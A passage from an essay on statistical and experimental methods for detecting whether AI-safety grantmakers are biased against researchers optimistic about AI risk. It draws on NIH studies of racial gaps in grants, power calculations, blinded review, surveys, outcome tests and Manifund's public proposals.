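That is a gap of 13 percentage points. After Ginther's team adjusted for education, employer, earlier grants and publications, a gap of about 10 points remained. This is strong evidence that something was wrong, but not proof of biased decisions, since the applications may have differed in unmeasured ways. The adjustments can also hide bias. If someone was denied a grant five years ago because of prejudice, adjusting for earlier grants treats that denial as a legitimate reason to refuse them now.

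Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, examined 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 to find the stage at which the gap between Black and white scientists' success rates arose. Black scientists succeeded 10.7% of the time and white scientists 17.7%. NIH reviewers discuss only the more promising half or so of applications. They discussed 44.0% of Black scientists' applications and 57.4% of white scientists', and they gave worse scores to the Black scientists' applications they discussed. The final decisions, which NIH's separate institutes make, did not add to the gap.

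Software then sorted the applications into 150 topics by their wording. More than a third of Black scientists' applications fell into just eight topics, six of which had below-average success rates. Adjusting for topic narrowed the gap among applications that reached discussion by about a fifth, from 3.2 points to 2.5. Topic made little difference at the earlier and larger hurdle of getting discussed at all. Taffe and Gilpin (2021), in *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*, complained that the study's title drew attention to topic choice even though about 80% of the gap was unrelated to it.

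Hoppe's team suspected that reviewers preferred some topics to others. Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, used the same data and traced the difference to the institutes that received the applications. Each institute has its own budget, and success rates for first-time applications ranged from 6% to 15% across institutes. The topics that Black scientists favoured tended to go to institutes with low success rates. After Lauer's team adjusted for this, those topics did no worse than others. But the same adjustment reduced their measure of the racial gap by only 14%.

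A safety funder's scope limits could affect success rates the way differences between NIH's institutes do. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call set a high bar for conceptual work, so optimists who mostly write essays would probably have succeeded less often than people who run experiments, even if reviewers were fair. With the funder's records, an analyst could compare optimists and others within each research area.

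The parallel does not hold when the proposal depends on the applicant's view. White scientists also apply to study health disparities, so an analyst can compare applicants of different races who chose the same topic. Proposals to show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely will come almost entirely from optimists, so there is almost nobody to compare them with. If the funder put all such proposals in a "low priority" category and the analyst controlled for category, the result would look fair even if the funder was biased. A report should therefore give the gap between optimists and other applicants both before and after controlling for research area.

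NIH asks applicants to state their race and keeps the answers from reviewers, but a safety funder rarely knows its applicants' views. Someone would have to classify the views of every applicant, not just the grantees. The funder would have to supply each application's date, research area, scores and result at each stage, including any recommendation that a donor turned down. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, so a study of it would also need a list of people whom staff considered and dropped, and such a list may not exist.

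### How many applications a study needs

Suppose optimists succeed 10% of the time and everyone else 20%. A study of a few dozen applications could easily miss this difference or find one that isn't there. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% *power*. If the two groups are the same size, the number of applications needed from each is roughly

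n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With success rates of 20% and 10%, the study would need 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or 196, applications from each group. If optimists succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, it would need about 900 from each group.

The groups can differ in size. With 1,900 applications from non-optimists, as in the earlier example, about 115 from optimists would be enough to detect the larger gap. Adding more applications from non-optimists after that would barely help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

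Even 115 applications may be more than optimists have ever submitted to any one safety funder. The Long-Term Future Fund received 825 applications in the eleven months to March 2024. At that rate, if one in fifty came from an optimist, the fund would need more than six years to receive 115 from optimists. Its standards have changed a great deal in much less time.

When a group is small, chance can also look like bias. Taffe and Gilpin estimate that NIH funded about 119 applications from white scientists with poor scores, between the 35th and 59th percentiles, and none from Black scientists in the same range. But Black scientists submit only about 2% of applications, so equal treatment would have produced perhaps two or three such awards, and getting none could easily be luck.

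A finding of "no significant difference" isn't proof of fairness, because a study with 30 optimists would have only about a one in five chance of detecting that their success rate was half everyone else's. It is better to decide in advance how big a gap would matter, then test whether the data can rule out a gap that big. With 30 optimists the data usually can't, and researchers should say so.

### Paired proposals

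An experiment avoids the problem of unequal proposals by presenting the same proposal under different names. In *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) took 48 real R01 proposals and replaced the lead scientist's name with an invented one that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. They paid 412 scientists $300 each to review three proposals and score them from 1 to 9. The invented names made almost no difference to the scores. The data ruled out an average advantage for white men of half a point or more, a quarter of the gap between the stronger and weaker proposals.

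This result applies only to the first reading of a proposal, before a panel discusses it. The sample also includes only projects that eventually won grants, because NIH releases information only about proposals it has funded. The team's "unfunded" proposals were earlier versions of those projects.

The researcher who wants to plant a hidden goal in a small model would make a good test case. Each grantmaker would see one of three versions of her proposal, all with the same experiment, budget and publication record. Her biography would cite an essay she wrote, which would argue that AI catastrophe is unlikely in the first version, warn of catastrophe in the second, and cover an unrelated topic in the third. If the optimistic version scored lower than the warning version, that would be decision bias as defined earlier, because the proposals would be equally good. The neutral version would show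 whether grantmakers were marking optimists down or marking worried people up.

Keeping reviewers from discovering that applicants' names were invented would be hard. Forscher's team told reviewers not to use outside sources, but 139 admitted looking something up, and the team dropped 34 who had discovered an invented name or searched for a paper in the lead scientist's biography. AI safety is a much smaller field than biomedicine, so a grantmaker who read about an unfamiliar optimist with a well-known essay would probably search for the essay.

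If the experimenters told grantmakers that the proposals were part of a study, the grantmakers might judge them more fairly than usual. Sending fake applications to a real fund would avoid this, but it would waste the fund's time and might make it suspicious of genuine applicants. The sample would also be small. Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff working on AI safety, and not all of them judge grants, so dividing them among three versions of a proposal would leave at most 23 readers for each. Asking each person to score several different proposals would help, but they would be more likely to guess the study's purpose.

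### Blinded review

A funder could also hide applicants' names from some of its reviewers and see whether the results change. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) did this with 1,200 old NIH applications. Of these, 400 came from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar original scores and careers, and 400 from randomly chosen white scientists. Three new reviewers read each application in full, and three others read a copy without names and institutions.

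With names visible, the matched white scientists scored better than the Black scientists by a small margin, a fifth of a standard deviation. Removing names cut the gap by about half, because white scientists' scores got worse while Black scientists' scores stayed the same. Reviewers may have been giving well-known applicants the benefit of the doubt rather than penalising anyone. But the test that the researchers had planned in advance was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), so the change may have been chance. Even with 400 applications in each group, the study had only a 70% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation.

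Reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group in about 22% of the blinded reviews. The figure would probably be higher in AI safety, where many applicants post their ideas on the same few websites.

Blinding also hides an applicant's identity but not their argument. If Belrose applied to study how concepts appear inside a network, a reviewer who didn't see her name might not guess her views, but they would be obvious if she applied to test the white-box argument. Blinded review could therefore detect prejudice against optimists who propose ordinary technical work, but not prejudice against optimistic hypotheses. A small fund that backs individuals has good reason to consider their past work, which blinding would hide. Redaction also takes time. NIH's contractor spent between 4 and 12 hours on each application, including checks.

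### Asking reviewers about opposing views

A survey is the cheapest design. Inbar and Lammers (2012), in *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, emailed all 1,939 people on a professional society's mailing list and asked whether a politically conservative perspective in a grant application would count against it. About one in four respondents said it would, at least "somewhat". More liberal respondents said they were more willing to discriminate.

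The survey also found that conservatives reported a much more hostile climate than liberals did, and that liberals tended not to notice the hostility. If the same is true of safety funders, a grantmaker could honestly say she has never seen hostility to optimists even if it exists.

But only 292 people took the survey on discrimination, about 15% of those invited, and people with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also described what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that the same journal issue carried five commentaries. Some questioned the study's rigour, though all agreed that ideological bias was a serious matter for the field. Nathan Honeycutt and Laura Freberg later put similar questions to academics in many subjects at four California universities. Conservatives again reported experiencing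 more hostility, but they were also willing to discriminate against liberals. This suggests that people in general mark down their opponents, so a fund run by optimists might be no fairer.

An anonymous survey of safety grantmakers would need questions that distinguish bias from scope limits. Grantmakers who are only applying a scope limit could answer yes to "Would you mark down a proposal that dismisses catastrophic risk?" It would be better to describe a proposal that is clearly within scope and ask whether the applicant's published optimism about AI would count against it.

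In 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues published a study of a real grant competition at a medical school, in which they randomly assigned proposals to evaluators. Evaluators gave lower scores to very novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because experts see more flaws. A grantmaker who has spent years on the case for AI danger might therefore judge an optimist's argument about it more harshly than a proposal in a field she barely knows, and an outsider could not tell whether knowledge or hostility was the reason.

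### Judging funders by their grantees' results

If a funder demands more from optimists than from other people, the optimists it funds should, on average, do better work than its other grantees. The *outcome test* checks for this pattern. It can use award-only data because it compares only people who got grants.

The trouble is that bias affects the borderline cases, and averages include everyone. In this invented example, the percentages are each project's chance of producing useful work:

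| | Weakest optimist funded | Average optimist funded | Weakest other grantee | Average other grantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair funder | 40% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Biased funder | 60% | 60% | 40% | 65% |

The fair funder uses the same 40% bar for everybody, but happens to receive some brilliant applications from optimists. Comparing averages would make it look biased. The biased funder demands 60% from optimists and only 40% from others, yet its optimists do slightly worse on average, because a few of its other grantees are outstanding. The average would clear it. (Economists call this the problem of *inframarginality*.)

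A sound test would compare grantees who only just got funded. Outsiders don't know who they were unless a funder publishes its scores or the order in which it would have funded more applicants if it had more money.

Hoppe's team came close to an outcome test. They found that NIH grants in the topics with the lowest application success rates typically led to more influential papers, measured by citations, than grants in the topics with the highest rates. We would expect this if reviewers had set the bar too high for unpopular topics, but the team compared typical grants rather than borderline ones. They also found no relationship between a grant's review score and the influence of its papers, at least in those topics. If the same is true in AI safety, even a funder's own scores may not identify its borderline grantees very well.

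Someone also has to judge the quality of the work, but most people who would cite or assess an optimist's paper on AI risk already have opinions about AI risk. A reassuring paper could get fewer citations because the field dislikes its result, or more because many researchers write rebuttals.

### Manifund's public proposals

Manifund is the best place for an outsider to start, because its site shows proposals whether or not anyone funds them. Manifund reports that its 22 regrantors have backed 201 projects with a total of $5.1 million. Its summary doesn't include the number of proposals they passed over, so an analyst would have to count those from the proposals themselves to calculate a success rate.

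Each proposal should have a row listing its date, research area, minimum budget and amount raised, along with the author's views, coded by the same rules used for grantees. The analyst should record regrants separately from ordinary donations. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, raised $238,000, of which $135,000 came from regrantors.

Some proposals are on the site because a regrantor had already decided to support them. Neel Nanda, for example, wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply. Counting such proposals under "everyone else" would overstate a stranger's chance of getting funded. They should go in a separate group, though whom regrantors invite is worth studying too.

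Regrantors also explain many of their choices in public, which is rare. Nanda was happy to fund the Asterisk blogging fellowship partly because he thought gaps in the funding system, rather than flaws in the project, explained why others hadn't funded it. It is sensible to check why a project lacks other funding, but an optimist whom a biased funder had refused might struggle to convince a regrantor that the refusal didn't reflect on the project. One funder's bias could then spread to people who don't share it.

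A study of Manifund's regrantors would not show how other funders behave. The average regrant is about $15,000, whereas the average 2025 grant in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund was about $1.7 million. Only 14 regrantors gave anything between April 2025 and June 2026, and two of them gave just $100 each, so the result would mostly describe the preferences of a dozen people. It would also leave out optimists who don't want to ask for money in public. Nobody formally refuses a Manifund proposal, so regrantors may have rejected an unfunded one or never read it.

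The site may have too few optimists for any statistical test, but a complete table would show whether any had asked for money. Nobody can say whether any have asked the larger funders.

### Before and after a change of view

A study could compare how a funder treated people before and after they publicly changed their minds about AI. This would hold each person's talent and background roughly constant, which comparisons between different people cannot do.

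A study has to account for changes in the funder's own standards. Suppose a group of researchers announced in spring 2023 that they no longer feared an AI catastrophe, and their success rate at the Long-Term Future Fund fell from 40% to 20%. The fund's overall success rate fell by about 18 points over roughly the same period, from 37.4% to 19.3%, so only about 2 of the group's 20 points would be left to explain. Subtracting the change in a comparison group is called *difference in differences*.

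One design compares how grant outcomes change for researchers who publish an essay announcing their new optimism with how they change for researchers whose views stay the same. It works only if the two groups' outcomes would otherwise have followed the same trend, and a change of mind often comes with other changes. A new optimist may lose interest in safety work, take a company job or start proposing different projects. Colleagues may have known about the new view for a year before the essay came out. Causation could also run the other way, if a refusal made someone more critical of the funder and its beliefs. Researchers who moved from optimism to worry would be a useful check, since a biased funder should treat them better after the change.

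Belrose's grant alone is weak evidence about bias, because there is no public record of earlier applications to compare it with. Full application histories from a handful of researchers would be more informative, and the researchers could publish them without waiting for a funder.

### What funders could publish

Lauer's team released their NIH data without names, along with their analysis code, and left out figures for any institute with 11 or fewer applications in a category. Safety funders could do the same, but privacy would be harder to protect because there are few optimists. Reporting that two optimists applied and neither succeeded might identify both of them. Combining several years of data would help, as would giving the full data to an outside auditor.

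Asking applicants about their views could also deter some of them. An independent body could ask after the funder has made its decision, make the question optional, and give the funder only totals. These figures would be enough for most of the tests above:

- The number of applications in each round, with separate counts for those that staff rejected without full review, refused after review, put on hold or funded.
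- The same counts for each research area, so that outsiders can see the effect of scope limits.
- How many grantees applied through an open call, and how many the funder approached.
- How many staff recommendations every donor declined.
- Success rates by applicants' own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, in a few broad bands, with small groups merged across years.
- The number of applications that fell just above and just below the bar, and how many in each group came from optimists, if there are enough to report safely.
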